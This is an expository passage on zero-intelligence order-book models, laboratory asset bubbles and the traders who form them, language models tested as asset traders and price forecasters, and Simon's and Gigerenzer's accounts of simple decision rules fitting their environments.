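| μ | Shares in new market orders per unit of time | shares / time |
| α | Shares in new limit orders per unit of price and time | shares / (price × time) |
| δ | Fraction of resting orders cancelled per unit of time | 1 / time |
| σ | Number of shares in each order | shares |

Market orders are equally likely to be buys or sells. Limit orders to buy arrive with equal probability at any price below the best ask, and limit orders to sell at any price above the best bid. The chance of an order in the next second is the same whatever has just happened. Prices are expressed as logarithms, so the difference between two prices is roughly a percentage. The model has a minimum price step, but it has little effect and is left out of the laws below.

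Although the orders are random, prices also depend on how the orders interact. For example, a new bid inside the spread raises the best bid, which changes where sell orders can rest and so affects later prices.

### The two laws

The first law gives the average spread, *s*:

s = (μ/α) · f(ε), where ε = σδ/μ and f(ε) ≈ 0.28 + 1.86 ε^(3/4).

The ratio ε compares how fast cancellations and market orders remove shares from the book. The second law gives the price diffusion rate, *D*:

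D = k · μ^(5/2) · δ^(1/2) · σ^(−1/2) · α^(−2),

where *k* is a constant. If prices wander at random, the variance of the price change over a time *t* is *Dt*, so quadrupling *D* doubles the typical price move.

Most of each formula follows from the units. The spread is a difference in price, and μ/α is the only combination of μ, α and δ that has units of price, because the shares and the time cancel. *D* has units of price squared per unit of time, and only μ²δ/α² has those units.

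Units alone don't determine how either formula depends on order size, because ε has no units and multiplying by any function of it leaves the formula's units unchanged. The researchers derived f(ε) from an approximate theory of the model. For diffusion, they found in simulations that *D* over short periods varied as (μ²δ/α²) · ε^(−1/2), which is another way of writing the second law.

Eric Smith and colleagues also explain the spread law without dimensional analysis. Limit orders to sell arrive inside a spread of width *s* at a rate of α*s*, while market orders to buy remove shares at a rate of μ/2. These rates are equal when *s* = μ/(2α). When the spread is wider than this, more limit orders arrive inside it and narrow it, and when it is narrower, fewer arrive and market orders widen it.

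The diffusion law has a weaker theoretical basis. Wakatsuki and Kanazawa (2025), in *Mean-field theory of the Santa Fe model revisited*, point out that the time between market orders, σ/μ, is a natural unit of time in the model, as is 1/δ. Using σ/μ, the same reasoning gives a diffusion rate of μ³/(σα²). They found that the approximate theory leads to this formula when market orders are much more frequent than cancellations, and that the 2003 work had made an error on this point. Their simulations confirmed that the spread varies as μ/α in this case. But diffusion over long periods matched neither formula, and nobody has yet derived the exponents that simulations produce.

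### Two stocks compared

Suppose two stocks differ only in how many impatient traders they attract. The rates below are invented, with price differences in percentage points.

| | Stock A | Stock B |
|---|---|---|
| Market orders, μ (shares per minute) | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Limit orders, α (shares per percentage point per minute) | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Cancellation rate, δ (per minute) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
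| Order size, σ (shares) | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| ε = σδ/μ | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Predicted spread | 0.10% | 0.19% |
| Predicted diffusion rate (A = 1) | 1 | 5.7 |

For stock A, μ/α is 0.3 and f(0.01) is about 0.34, so the spread is about 0.10%, or 1 cent on a $10 share. For stock B, μ/α is twice as large, at 0.6, but f is slightly smaller, at 0.31. Stock B's diffusion rate is 2^(5/2), or about 5.7, times stock A's, so its typical price move over a given time is about 2.4 times as large.

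If stock B also attracted twice as many limit orders, its spread would fall to 0.09% and its diffusion rate to 1.4 times stock A's. The spread therefore depends mostly on how many traders demand an immediate trade compared with how many are willing to wait, and busy trading doesn't widen it by itself.

### The test on eleven stocks

Farmer and colleagues used records from the London Stock Exchange's electronic order book for 11 stocks, including Vodafone. The records covered 434 trading days between August 1998 and April 2000 and contained about six million orders and cancellations. The researchers had built the model and derived its predictions before looking at the data.

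For each stock, they measured the average order rates and order size, put them into the two formulas, and compared the results with the actual spread and diffusion rate over the same period. They plotted the logarithm of each actual value against the logarithm of the prediction. If a formula is correct, the stocks should lie on a line with a slope of 1.

| | Slope | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
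| Spread | 0.99 ± 0.10 | 96% |
| Diffusion rate | 1.33 ± 0.25 | 76% |

The researchers compare the laws to the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature at any moment but doesn't predict tomorrow's pressure. The laws likewise aren't forecasts. Each percentage describes differences between only 11 averages. When the researchers compared different days for the same stock, the slopes were often well below 1, which they attributed to order rates and spreads persisting strongly from day to day.

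The test also reveals little about the absolute size of the spread, though it does support the model's account of how the spread varies from stock to stock. Real traders place most limit orders near the best prices, whereas the model spreads them evenly. To measure α, the researchers had to choose a price window near the best prices and count only the orders inside it. They describe the choice as somewhat arbitrary, and a different window could have raised or lowered all the predicted spreads.

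The model's units also made it easier to compare stocks by *price impact*, the average price change that a market order of a given size causes. The impact curves for the 11 stocks looked very different, but they nearly coincided, with differences of about 8%, when the researchers measured order size in units of μ/δ and price changes in units of μ/α. Impact grew roughly as the fourth root of order size, so large orders moved prices by less than one would expect from the effect of small ones. A rival theory, which assumed that traders maximise profits, had predicted a square root. But the random model predicted larger differences between stocks than the data showed.

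### How much credit the rules deserve

Farmer and colleagues concluded that, for some purposes, the constraints of the double auction may matter more than strategy. They could argue this partly because their model only had to explain how order rates lead to spreads and price movements. They left aside why traders choose those rates, which they expected to be the harder question.

Strategy may therefore affect the predictions through the measured rates. A trader who expects bad news may cancel orders or sell immediately, which changes δ or μ before the formulas are applied. Gode and Sunder replaced the traders' bids with random ones, but this test kept the real traders' overall choice between waiting and trading at once. It randomised only the timing, direction and price of individual orders.

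Prices may also affect orders. Mike and Farmer (2007), in *An empirical behavioral model of liquidity and volatility*, found that about half of new orders traded immediately when the spread was very narrow, compared with about 15% on average. Market orders were therefore more common when the spread was narrow, even though in the model they widen it. A formula that fits the averages cannot separate these two effects.

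The model's traders also have no values or costs, so their trades produce no surplus and the model cannot be used to test whether shares go to the people who value them most. The traders don't seek profit, and they leave opportunities that real traders would take. After a market order pushes the price up, the next change is more likely to be down, because resting orders are sparse near the best prices and denser further away. Someone could profit by betting on these reversals. Farmer and colleagues acknowledge that real markets do not offer such opportunities.

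This flaw becomes serious over longer periods because the reversals cancel many of the short-run price movements. The model's long-run diffusion rate is therefore lower than its short-run rate by a factor of the order of 1/ε, or about 100 for stock A, whereas real prices diffuse at nearly the same rate over both periods. The 76% result used the short-run formula, and the long-run formula fitted poorly. The researchers wrote that the short-run formula worked "for reasons we do not fully understand".

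A difference between real order flow and the model helps to explain the missing reversals. In the model, a buy order is equally likely to follow a buy or a sell. On the London exchange, orders tend to follow others of the same type. Mike and Farmer report that this persistence is detectable over 10,000 transactions, or several weeks. Large investors probably contribute to it by splitting big purchases into many small ones. Persistent buying keeps pushing prices up, which offsets the reversals that the order book would otherwise produce.

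Farmer and Geanakoplos (2008), in *The virtues and vices of equilibrium and the future of financial economics*, view the inefficiency more favourably. If a model with exploitable prices still predicts the size of price movements, those movements may not depend on traders removing every opportunity for profit. They add that Lawrence Glosten's well-known equilibrium model of the order book did not match the data very well. Their argument is reasonable for short-run movements and spreads, but it doesn't extend to the long-run behaviour of prices, where the random model fails.

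### Repairs and replacements

Mike and Farmer replaced each random element with a pattern they had found in the orders for one stock, AstraZeneca. Buy orders now tended to follow buy orders, and sell orders to follow sell orders. Limit orders clustered near the best prices, and the chance of cancellation depended on the state of the order book. They then tested the model on 25 sets of data without adjusting anything to fit prices. It worked very well for ten of them, all from stocks with low volatility and small price steps. AstraZeneca's average spread was 0.139%, and the model predicted 0.138%. For nine sets with higher volatility, the predictions were too low, in one case 0.19% instead of 0.68%. In the other six, resting orders piled up without limit. Prices in the revised model were still too predictable.

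Other researchers let the order rates respond to the market. In the *queue-reactive* model of 2015, the rates depend on how many orders are already waiting at each price. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) simplifies this by making them depend on the spread and on the imbalance between resting buy and sell orders. *Endogenous Liquidity Crises* (2019) adds feedback from past price changes to the Santa Fe model. A very large order book never runs out of orders to trade against if the feedback is below a critical strength, but is certain to do so eventually if the feedback is stronger.

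Ravagnani and Lillo (2025), in *Modeling metaorder impact with a Non-Markovian Zero Intelligence model*, studied how the price changes when an investor splits a large purchase into many market orders. Using a day of trading in Tesla shares to set the model's rates, they found that each order in the random model permanently raised the price by about 5 cents. A purchase of 100 orders therefore raised it by about $5, and a purchase of 200 orders by about $10. In real markets, the price rises more and more slowly during a large purchase and partly falls back afterwards.

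One change to the model reproduced this pattern. After a price rise, a new limit order became more likely to be an offer to sell, as one would expect if some investors had a selling price in mind. This change reintroduces something like the private values that the Santa Fe model had left out.

Some newer models keep the random orders but drop the assumption that they are independent. In a *Hawkes process*, each order temporarily makes further orders more likely, so trading comes in bursts. *Diffusive Limit of Hawkes Driven Order Book Dynamics With Liquidity Migration* (2025) still describes this approach as zero intelligence.

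Researchers who train neural networks to generate realistic orders now use random order flow as a null model. *What Do Foundation Models for Market Microstructure Learn?* (2026) tests networks on four kinds of artificial market, the simplest with independent random orders. *FlowLOB* (2026) uses a zero-intelligence baseline for its simulations of Hong Kong stocks. *TradeFM* (2026) also uses one, to check whether a network has learned more than a market's basic structure. Its baseline draws the timing, size and price of each order from distributions fitted to 450 million trades, so it relies more on data about real traders' behaviour than the 2005 model did.

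## Price bubbles in laboratory asset markets

In a laboratory, the experimenter decides what an asset pays and so can tell when its price is too high. Using this method, Smith, Suchanek and Williams (1988) found in *Bubbles, Crashes, and Endogenous Expectations in Experimental Spot Asset Markets* that people often priced an asset incorrectly in a double auction, although Vernon Smith's auctions for ordinary goods had usually come close to equilibrium.

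### An asset that lasts 15 periods

In the version that became standard, a share lasts for 15 trading periods. At the end of each period it pays a dividend of 0, 8, 28 or 60 cents, with equal probability, and after the last dividend it is worthless. The average dividend is (0 + 8 + 28 + 60)/4 = 24 cents. A share's *fundamental value* is the total of the dividends it is still expected to pay. This is 15 × 24 cents = $3.60 at the start and falls by 24 cents a period, to $1.92 at the start of period 8 and 24 cents at the start of period 15. Porter and Smith report in *Stock Market Bubbles in the Laboratory* that the experimenters told traders the remaining value before every period to prevent misunderstandings.

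Each trader started with some cash and usually some shares, and could both buy and sell. Cash and shares carried over from one period to the next, unlike the cards in Smith's classroom auctions.

If traders all know a share's fundamental value and don't mind risk, its price should start at $3.60 and fall by 24 cents a period. In 14 of the 22 experiments that Williams and colleagues count, prices instead rose above fundamental value and then crashed. Porter and Smith report that among beginners, prices typically reached two to three times fundamental value. Booms lasted 10 or 11 periods, and the average share changed hands five or six times. Prices nearly always fell back to fundamental value by the last period.

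Someone who pays $3.00 for a share at the start of period 10 can expect only $1.44 in dividends. By period 13, a share can pay at most $1.80 more (3 × 60 cents), so anyone who buys one for more than that must resell it to avoid a loss.

The researchers also asked traders to predict the next period's average price and paid a reward for the best forecasts. The average forecast missed the jumps and turning points, and caught up one period later. The number of bids and offers was a better guide. Williams and colleagues related the change in the average price P to the number of bids to buy (B) and offers to sell (O) in the previous period:

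P(t) − P(t−1) = α + β[B(t−1) − O(t−1)].

When bids and offers are equal in number, the price should change by α, which in theory is −24 cents because the share has one fewer dividend left to pay. If β were 2 cents, 20 more bids than offers would add 40 cents, and the price would rise by 16 cents. The researchers interpreted extra bids as a sign that traders expected to profit from rising prices. The equation often predicted turning points, but Porter and Smith report that it explained between 4% and 63% of the price changes, depending on the experiment.

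### Why the auction does not hold prices down

In a goods market without resale, a buyer whose card is marked 8 loses money by paying 9, whatever anyone else does. But a buyer can reasonably pay $3.50 for a share with only $2.40 of expected dividends left if they expect to sell it for $4.00 next period. A share's value to a buyer therefore depends on what other people will pay for it, and those people have to make the same guess about others.

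An asset market of this kind also has no surplus to realise, because every share pays the same dividends whoever owns it and one trader's profit from trading is another's loss. Duffy and Ünver (2003), in *Asset Price Bubbles and Crashes with Near-Zero-Intelligence Traders*, point out that rational, profit-maximising people would have no reason to trade at all. Allocative efficiency, the measure on which Gode and Sunder's random bidders did so well, therefore can't be used to judge whether the market is working, and the only prediction that can fail is the one about prices.

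Prices also cannot drift towards equilibrium as they did among Gode and Sunder's random bidders, because traders stay in the market after they trade. Someone who buys a share can sell it a minute later.

But resale doesn't always produce a bubble. In *Randomized Double Auctions*, Sherstyuk, Phankitnirundorn and Roberts (2020) let people resell goods within each period while supply varied at random. People resold a lot, especially those with little to gain from ordinary trade, and average efficiency started at only 65–85%, but prices still came close to equilibrium within each period. The goods had a value in use that differed from unit to unit and was paid at the end of the same period, so traders had more than other people's bids to guide them.

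### Remedies that mostly failed

Economists suggested many ways the experimental design might have caused the 1988 bubbles. Traders with few shares may have been buying to balance their holdings, or uncertainty about dividends may have kept traders from agreeing on a price. Porter and Smith reviewed 72 experiments, many of which tested such explanations by changing one feature of the market. The results below are for people trading in such a market for the first time.

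| Change | Effect on bubbles |
|---|---|
| Everyone starts with the same cash and shares | No significant effect |
| Every dividend is exactly 24 cents | No smaller, and they last longer |
| Traders may sell shares they don't own and buy them back later (*short selling*) | No smaller, with more trading |
| Traders may borrow money to buy shares | Larger |
| Buyer and seller each pay a 10-cent fee per trade | Smaller, but no shorter |
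| Managers, business owners and dealers replace students | No significant effect |

Most of these tests used only two to four markets, so they could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, they make it unlikely that unequal portfolios or uncertain dividends were the main cause of the bubbles. One of the most severe bubbles in the original series occurred among small-business owners from Tucson, Arizona.

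*Bubbles and Financial Professionals* (Weitzel, Huber and colleagues, 2020) reports a later experiment with a much larger sample: 412 finance professionals and 502 students in 116 markets. The professionals' markets were also prone to bubbles when traders started with a lot of cash or received more during the experiment.

In theory, a few well-informed traders should be able to stop a bubble by selling when the price is too high. To test this, experimenters had three graduate students read the 1988 paper, told them the number of bids and offers in each period, and put them in a market with six or nine ordinary traders. If the ordinary traders had already traded in one such market and the informed students could sell short, prices stayed near the fundamental value. When the ordinary traders were beginners, the informed students had sold everything they could by period 11, but the price was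 still too high. They then had to buy back the shares they had sold short, which kept the price from falling to the fundamental value at the end.

### Speculation and confusion

Beginners might overpay because they hope to sell to someone who will pay even more, which economists call the *greater fool* explanation. They might also misunderstand the asset. In 2001, Vivian Lei, Charles Noussair and Charles Plott distinguished between these explanations by letting each trader only buy or only sell, so nobody could profit from resale.

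Duffy and Ünver describe a version in which a share lasted 12 periods and paid an average of 10 cents per period, so its value started at $1.20. Two of the three markets still had a bubble and a crash. Even if every dividend were the highest possible, a share bought at the start would pay only about $1.60, and this maximum fell as the market went on. About 39% of trades were at prices above the maximum at the time, so those buyers were certain to lose money unless they resold their shares. Another 17% were at prices below the least a share could still pay, so those sellers would have earned more by keeping their shares.

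Speculation is therefore not necessary for a bubble. People may still speculate when resale is possible, and this result does not show how much that adds to a bubble. Lei, Noussair and Plott also found that bubbles were rarer when the traders who could not resell shares had a second market, for an ordinary good. This suggests that some people buy shares because they came to trade and have nothing else to do.

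In *Thar she bursts*, Michael Kirchler, Jürgen Huber and Thomas Stöckl looked for the source of the confusion. They varied whether the fundamental value fell or stayed constant, and whether cash grew relative to the value of the shares. In the standard design, the fundamental value falls and relative cash grows. For example, a market might start with $50 in cash and 18 shares worth $64.80 in total. After ten periods of average dividends, traders have $93.20 in cash and the shares are worth only $21.60.

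Prices were far from the fundamental value when that value fell, and they were too high when the relative amount of cash also grew. In a questionnaire, participants said they had expected the value to stay constant, as people might reasonably expect of a company's shares. When the experimenters called the asset the stock of a "depletable gold mine", mispricing fell significantly. The rules and payments were the same, so the description must have changed how people understood the asset, or how well they thought other traders understood it.

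A falling fundamental value cannot fully explain bubbles. Noussair, Stéphane Robin and Bernard Ruffieux kept the value constant by making the average dividend zero and paying a fixed amount per share at the end. According to Duffy and Ünver, four of their eight markets still had bubbles.

### What traders learn from a crash

The most reliable way to shrink a bubble is to run the market again with the same people. Porter and Smith give these averages for the standard design, where size measures how far prices swung relative to the share's value:

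| Previous markets | Experiments | Size | Length in periods | Times each share changed hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 1.21 | 9.2 | 5.8 |
| One | 4 | 0.75 | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| Two | 3 | 0.10 | 3.0 | 1.6 |

Seven experiments with experienced traders are a small sample, but a large replication found a similar result. In 2024, Christoph Huber and colleagues tested 17 claims about laboratory asset markets after publicly registering their plans. They found that prices were substantially closer to the fundamental value when a group traded in a second market, according to FORRT's record of *Thar She Blows* in an atlas of replications.

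In *Thar She Blows*, Hussam, Porter and Smith (2008) concluded that experience removes bubbles only if the environment stays much the same. When they put people whose earlier markets had settled down into a market with much more cash and less certain dividends, bubbles returned. In 28 new sessions, they also found that when groups traded under these conditions from the start, a bubble occasionally occurred even in their third market.

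For bubbles to shrink, the other traders also have to be experienced. In *Bubbles and Experience*, new people replaced either one third or two thirds of the traders each time the market was repeated, and bubbles had not shrunk significantly by the third repetition. This fits the failure of the informed graduate students. A trader who knows the fundamental value still has to predict whether others will trade at it, and traders who have been through a crash together may learn to expect that they will.

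### Random traders in markets that extend over time

If experience removes bubbles, inexperienced traders might behave like random traders, who learn nothing. Miller (2002), in *Don’t Let Your Robots Grow Up To Be Traders*, tested random bidders in a goods market with two seasons. Demand was higher in the second season, and buyers could carry over units bought in the first. The equilibrium price would be $1.40 in the first season and $2.00 in the second if buyers carried over nothing, and $1.70 in both if they carried over four units.

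Human groups found roughly the right number of units to carry over. Efficiency was 92.6% the first time they traded and at least 95% after that. Miller's random bidders obeyed the no-loss constraint but could not compare the two seasons. They bought their most valuable units first, and many of those were for the second season, so they bought too much too early. First-season prices averaged slightly above $2.00, and the price then dropped to about $1.34. Their efficiency averaged about 88%.

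Miller compares this to a bubble and a crash, and suggests that naive people may behave somewhat like random bidders. The comparison is loose, because no bidder paid more than a unit was worth to it and nobody could resell. The simulation does show that people in the two-season market contributed something the rules did not, by noticing the price difference and planning around it.

To model the asset market, Duffy and Ünver dropped Gode and Sunder's no-loss constraint, which would have forced every trade to take place at the fundamental value, and let traders offer any price they could afford. They also made each trader's price depend partly on the previous period's average price, and made traders less likely to buy as the end of the market approached. The model follows a version of the 1988 experiment in which the fundamental value started at $3.60 and fell by only 12 cents a period, because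 the average dividend was 12 cents and each share paid another $1.80 at the end.

On each turn, a trader becomes a buyer or a seller at random. The chance of becoming a buyer falls from about 48% in the first period to 25% in the last. The trader then names the price

0.152 × (random number) + 0.848 × (average price in the previous period).

The random number lies between 0 and about 4.08 times the current fundamental value, and buyers cannot bid more than the cash they have. Period 1 has no earlier price, so the model uses zero. The average random number in that period is about $7.35, so the average price named is 0.152 × $7.35 ≈ $1.12, or 69% below the fundamental value. In period 2 the average price named is about 0.152 × $7.11 + 0.848 × $1.12 ≈ $2.03. By period 4 it is about $3.35, above the fundamental value of $3.24. Later, the shrinking range of random numbers and the growing share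 of sellers pull prices down again.

None of these traders buys in order to resell at a profit, yet the model reproduces the rise in prices above value and a modest fall near the end. The average swing in prices relative to the value was 1.35, compared with 1.38 in the human markets. Each share changed hands 6.9 times on average, compared with 7.0 in the human markets.

### Why a good fit says little about the cause

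These matches are less impressive because Duffy and Ünver chose the range of the random numbers, the weight on past prices, the decline in buying and the number of turns per period to make prices and trading volume fit the human data. The range also builds in overpricing, since random prices that go up to about four times the value average about twice the value. Prices rise because they start at zero and the model gives past prices a heavy weight. When the researchers removed the influence of past prices, the traders still overpaid, but prices no longer started low and climbed.

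The random model shows that bubbles can arise without speculation, as Lei, Noussair and Plott had already found in experiments with people. But a model in which traders speculate could also fit the same prices.

The model had mixed results when applied to other experiments without refitting, which is a stricter test. In one design, where shares paid nothing until the end, it correctly produced smaller price swings than before, but they were still larger than those among people (1.17 versus 0.78). In markets where the shares' value stayed constant, bubbles formed in 95 of 100 simulations, compared with half of the human groups. Each share changed hands 1.4 times in the simulations and 4.2 times among people. The model also cannot explain why experience reduces bubbles, as Duffy and Ünver acknowledge, because its traders never take account of what they earned or lost.

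The model is more useful for checking how to interpret the data. Williams and colleagues had argued that the link between extra bids and later price rises showed that traders expected to profit from rising prices. Duffy and Ünver found the same link among their programs, with a coefficient β of 3.3 cents, close to the 2.9 and 3.8 cents in two of the three human markets they compared. Because the programs have no expectations about prices, the link alone cannot be evidence that human traders do.

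### Language models as asset traders

Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, ran a related asset market with six language models, all released in 2024 or earlier, and with 19 human groups. The task was easier than the 1988 one in an important respect, because a share's value never changed. Shares paid an average of 0.7 per period, cash earned 5% interest, and each share paid 14 at the end of the 30 periods. Since 0.7/0.05 = 14, a share was always worth 14. Traders submitted orders at the same time each period instead of bidding continuously.

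Each model traded against copies of itself in three markets with 20 traders. The copies could leave notes for themselves from one period to the next. The table shows the typical distance from 14, calculated as the square root of the reported mean squared error.

| Traders | Typical distance from 14 | Price pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | Close to value |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | Close to value |
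| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 | Below value, then a recovery |
| Mistral Large | 2.4 | Small bubble and crash |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 | Bubble and crash |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 | Steady rise without a crash |
| People | 20.7 | Large bubble |

Henning and colleagues conclude that language models are a poor substitute for human participants, which is well supported, at least for the models they tested. Their other conclusion, that language models generally price assets rationally, is too broad, since they classed only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o as rational and three of the other four models as closest to human behaviour. When they put four copies of each model in the same market, one of three runs produced a noticeable bubble.

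Prices near 14 are also weak evidence of how a model chose them, since a one-line program that always offered 14 would do even better. The models may have worked out the value from the instructions or recognised a famous experiment from their training data.

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Their agents only forecast prices and did not trade. In each of 50 periods, six agents predicted the next period's price, and a formula set the current one:

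price = (average forecast + 3)/1.05.

If everyone forecasts 60, adding the average dividend of 3 and dividing by 1.05 to reflect 5% interest gives a price of 60, the fundamental value. If everyone forecasts 100, the price is about 98. High forecasts are therefore nearly self-fulfilling, and the pull back towards 60 is weak. Agents earned more the closer their forecasts were to the actual price, and nothing if they missed by more than 7, so an agent who kept forecasting 60 while the price was near 100 would earn nothing.

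The price can move away from 60 even when every forecast is correct. If it starts at 70 and everyone expects its distance from 60 to grow by 5% each period, the next prices are 70.50 and about 71.03, as forecast. Economists call this a *rational bubble*. But it would reach only about 169 by period 50, and Saxena and colleagues counted a bubble only if the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods.

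Some models met that strict definition when they forecast alongside copies of themselves, while some of the most advanced settled on the fundamental value. Mixed groups were less predictable, and the same combination of models could stay stable in one run and produce repeated bubbles in another. This sometimes happened when only a minority of the models in the group formed bubbles with their own copies.

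The advanced models did not reliably steady these mixed markets. When other agents extrapolated recent price changes, the advanced models began to do the same. This could earn them more than their less sophisticated competitors, but it also made prices more volatile. Gemini 3 Flash appeared to reason about what the others would forecast, and its higher profits came with larger price swings. In this market, when individual agents optimised better, the price sometimes moved further from the value economists usually predict.

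## Simon's ant and the fit between simple rules and their surroundings

The double auction kept prices close to equilibrium in Smith's goods markets but not in his asset markets. The rules and traders were similar in both, so most of the difference must have come from the environment. Herbert Simon, who won the 1978 Nobel prize in economics for his work on decision-making, spent much of his career studying how an environment can make simple behaviour look clever or make it fail.

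### The ant on the beach

Simon opened the chapter "The Psychology of Thinking" in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969, last revised 1996) with an ant walking home across a beach. It detours round pebbles and climbs slopes at an angle, so its path is irregular and hard to describe. The ant knows roughly where home is but can't see far ahead, and deals with each obstacle when it gets there. Simon proposed that the ant is quite simple, and that the complexity of its behaviour is "largely a reflection of the complexity of the environment in which it finds itself".

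If Simon was right, another small creature with the same home should take a similar path, and so should a machine with a few rules such as "climb steep slopes at an angle". He had in mind the electromechanical tortoises that Grey Walter built around 1950. They moved towards moderate light, changed course when they bumped into something and returned to a charging station when their batteries ran low. *Models of Environment* (Miłkowski, 2016) traces the link to the tortoises back to Simon's work of the 1950s.

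Simon called his claim an empirical hypothesis, and one way to test it is to watch ants on ground without obstacles. Desert ants wander in search of food, but on open ground they run home in a nearly straight line. In 2006, Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf let ants walk 10 metres to a feeder, then lengthened some ants' legs with stilts and shortened others'. On the way home, the ants on stilts went about 15 metres before they began searching for the nest, and those with shortened legs went less than 6. All the ants crossed the same ground, so the difference came from the ants themselves, which seem to measure distance by their steps. An explanation of how an ant gets home therefore has to include its navigation, even if the beach can explain the bends in its path.

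Simon then replaced "ant" with "man", with two qualifications. He limited the claim to thinking, and he counted a person's memory as part of the environment. He had already suggested in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that some of the environment might lie inside the organism. Counting memory this way makes the hypothesis much easier to defend, because everything a doctor or a chess player has learned then belongs to the environment. Smith's students, unlike random bidders, remembered earlier prices. By Simon's accounting, that memory would be part of the students' environment, so its effects would be credited to the environment instead of to their ability.

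His evidence came from puzzles such as SEND + MORE = MONEY, in which each letter stands for a different digit. There are 1,814,400 ways to assign digits to the eight letters. But two four-digit numbers add up to less than 20,000, so M must be 1, which means O must be 0, and only 20,160 possibilities remain. Efficient solvers have to use such features, so their behaviour largely follows the structure of the puzzle. Solvers' own limits show mainly where their performance falls short. According to Miłkowski's chapter in Frantz and Marsh's *Minds, Models and Milieux* (2016), Simon found that people didn't always discover good strategies and couldn't hold enough in short-term memory to use the most efficient ones.

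In 1990 Simon compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors whose two blades are "the structure of task environments and the computational capabilities of the actor". Someone who studied only the environment or only the actor would not understand the behaviour.

### An organism looking for food

Simon had worked out a mathematical example of the two blades in a 1956 paper, "Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment". He imagined an organism with "very simple perceptual and choice mechanisms" that needs only food. It moves through a maze of branching paths where a few of the branch points have a meal. The model has four quantities, shown here with invented values:

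| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Share of branch points with food | 1 in 10,000 |
| *d* | Paths leading on from each point | 4 |
| *v* | Number of moves ahead the organism can see | 5 |
| *H* | Moves it can make between meals without starving | 105 |

If paths never rejoin, each move brings *d*^*v* new points into view, here 4⁵ = 1,024. The chance that none of them has food is (1 − *p*)^(*d*^*v*), or about 90%. Food may be *v* moves away when the organism first sees it, so it has *H* − *v* moves in which to spot a meal. The probability that it survives until the next meal is therefore

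P = 1 − (1 − *p*)^[(*H* − *v*) · *d*^*v*].

In the example, the organism's chance of finding food before it starves is 1 − 0.9999^102,400, or about 99.996%. It starves in roughly one search out of 28,000, although only one point in 10,000 has food. It has no map and no memory of where it has been. It walks at random until it sees food and then goes straight there.

| Change to the example | Chance of reaching the next meal |
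|---|---|
| None | 99.996% |
| It sees four moves ahead | 92.5% |
| It sees three moves ahead | 48% |
| Food is ten times rarer | 64% |
| Food is ten times rarer, but it can make 205 moves | 87% |

The organism's eyesight, its capacity to store energy and the food supply can compensate for one another. *Simon's satisficing forager model on a lattice*, a loose computer version of his model, likewise shows that vision is important when resources are rare and that moving fairly directly helps.

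Simon also turned the model into a short story, which Club Troppo's *a short story by herbert simon* (2020) reproduces. A man called Hugo lives alone in a windowless castle. Each room has four or five exits with glass doors that lock behind him, and he can see five or six rooms ahead. He takes ten minutes to cross a room and usually sees a laid table within an hour or two. With the numbers in the example, this would take about ten rooms, or 100 minutes.

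Hugo runs into trouble when he develops tastes and begins to pass tables that lack French bread or ripe olives. The search then takes up nearly all his waking hours. The castle has not changed, but fewer of its tables meet his standards. If he accepted only one table in ten and held to that, his chance of reaching the next meal would fall to 64%. He doesn't starve, because he lowers his standards when he is hungry. Once, he rejects four tables, walks for three more hours and eats at a fifth that is no better. Simon calls this *satisficing*, which means taking the first option that meets a standard and adjusting the standard depending on how the search goes.

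Stefano Fiori, also in Frantz and Marsh, points out that an organism with several needs can manage in much the same way. It sets priorities among them and, unlike the shopper in economic theory, never has to calculate how much of one good is worth giving up for another. Fiori also notes that Hugo lives in a world somebody else has organised, since someone must lay the tables. The formula takes the supply of food as given, as Becker took prices as given. If many Hugos shared the castle, they would empty one another's tables and *p* would depend on how they all searched. Traders in a market are always in that position, because much of what each one faces is other people's bids and asks.

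### Deciding by one good reason

Starting in the 1990s, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues looked for simple rules that people might use and for the environments in which those rules work. They call a rule *ecologically rational* when its structure fits that of the environment, so whether a rule is rational depends on where it is used.

Their best-known rule is *take the best*, which chooses between two options, such as which of two cities has more inhabitants. It uses *cues*, facts that tend to go with the answer, such as whether a city has a team in the top football league. A cue's *validity* is the share of correct answers it gives among the pairs it tells apart. The rule has three steps:

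1. Look up the most valid cue for both options.
2. If only one option has it, stop and choose that option.
3. Otherwise go on to the next most valid cue, and guess if none are left.

Suppose city A has the first cue but not the second or third, while city B has only the second and third. Take-the-best chooses A from the first cue alone. A more thorough method would give each cue a weight and add up the weights of the cues each city has. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, A scores 4 and B scores 3, so this method also chooses A. The two methods would agree on every pair of cities, because each weight is larger than all the later ones together. With weights of 4, 3 and 2, however, B would win by 5 to 4. Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage proved in 1999 that if the weights fall fast enough, a weighted sum with the cues in the same order cannot do better than take-the-best.

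This explains why ignoring information can be harmless, but not why it might help. In the same year, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared several methods on 20 real data sets, on subjects such as house prices and school dropout rates. They fitted each method to half of the data and tested it on the other half.

| Method | Cues looked up | Correct on the data used to set it up | Correct on new data |
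|---|---|---|---|
| Take the best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Counting all cues equally | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Multiple regression estimates the weights that best fit the data it is given. It ranked first on that data and last on new data, because some of the patterns it had fitted were due to chance. The take-the-best rule estimates only the order of the cues and the direction of each, so it is less likely to fit chance patterns. It beat regression on new data by three percentage points, and some of the data sets were very small. With more data, regression's weights become more accurate, and the advantage of take-the-best should shrink or disappear.

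### Dividing money equally

The second rule, which economists call *1/N*, is to divide savings equally among the available assets. In standard portfolio theory, an investor should instead calculate the mix that gives the best return for its risk. To do so, the investor must estimate each asset's average return and variance, and how each pair of assets moves together. For 25 assets, that means 25 + 25 + 300 = 350 estimates.

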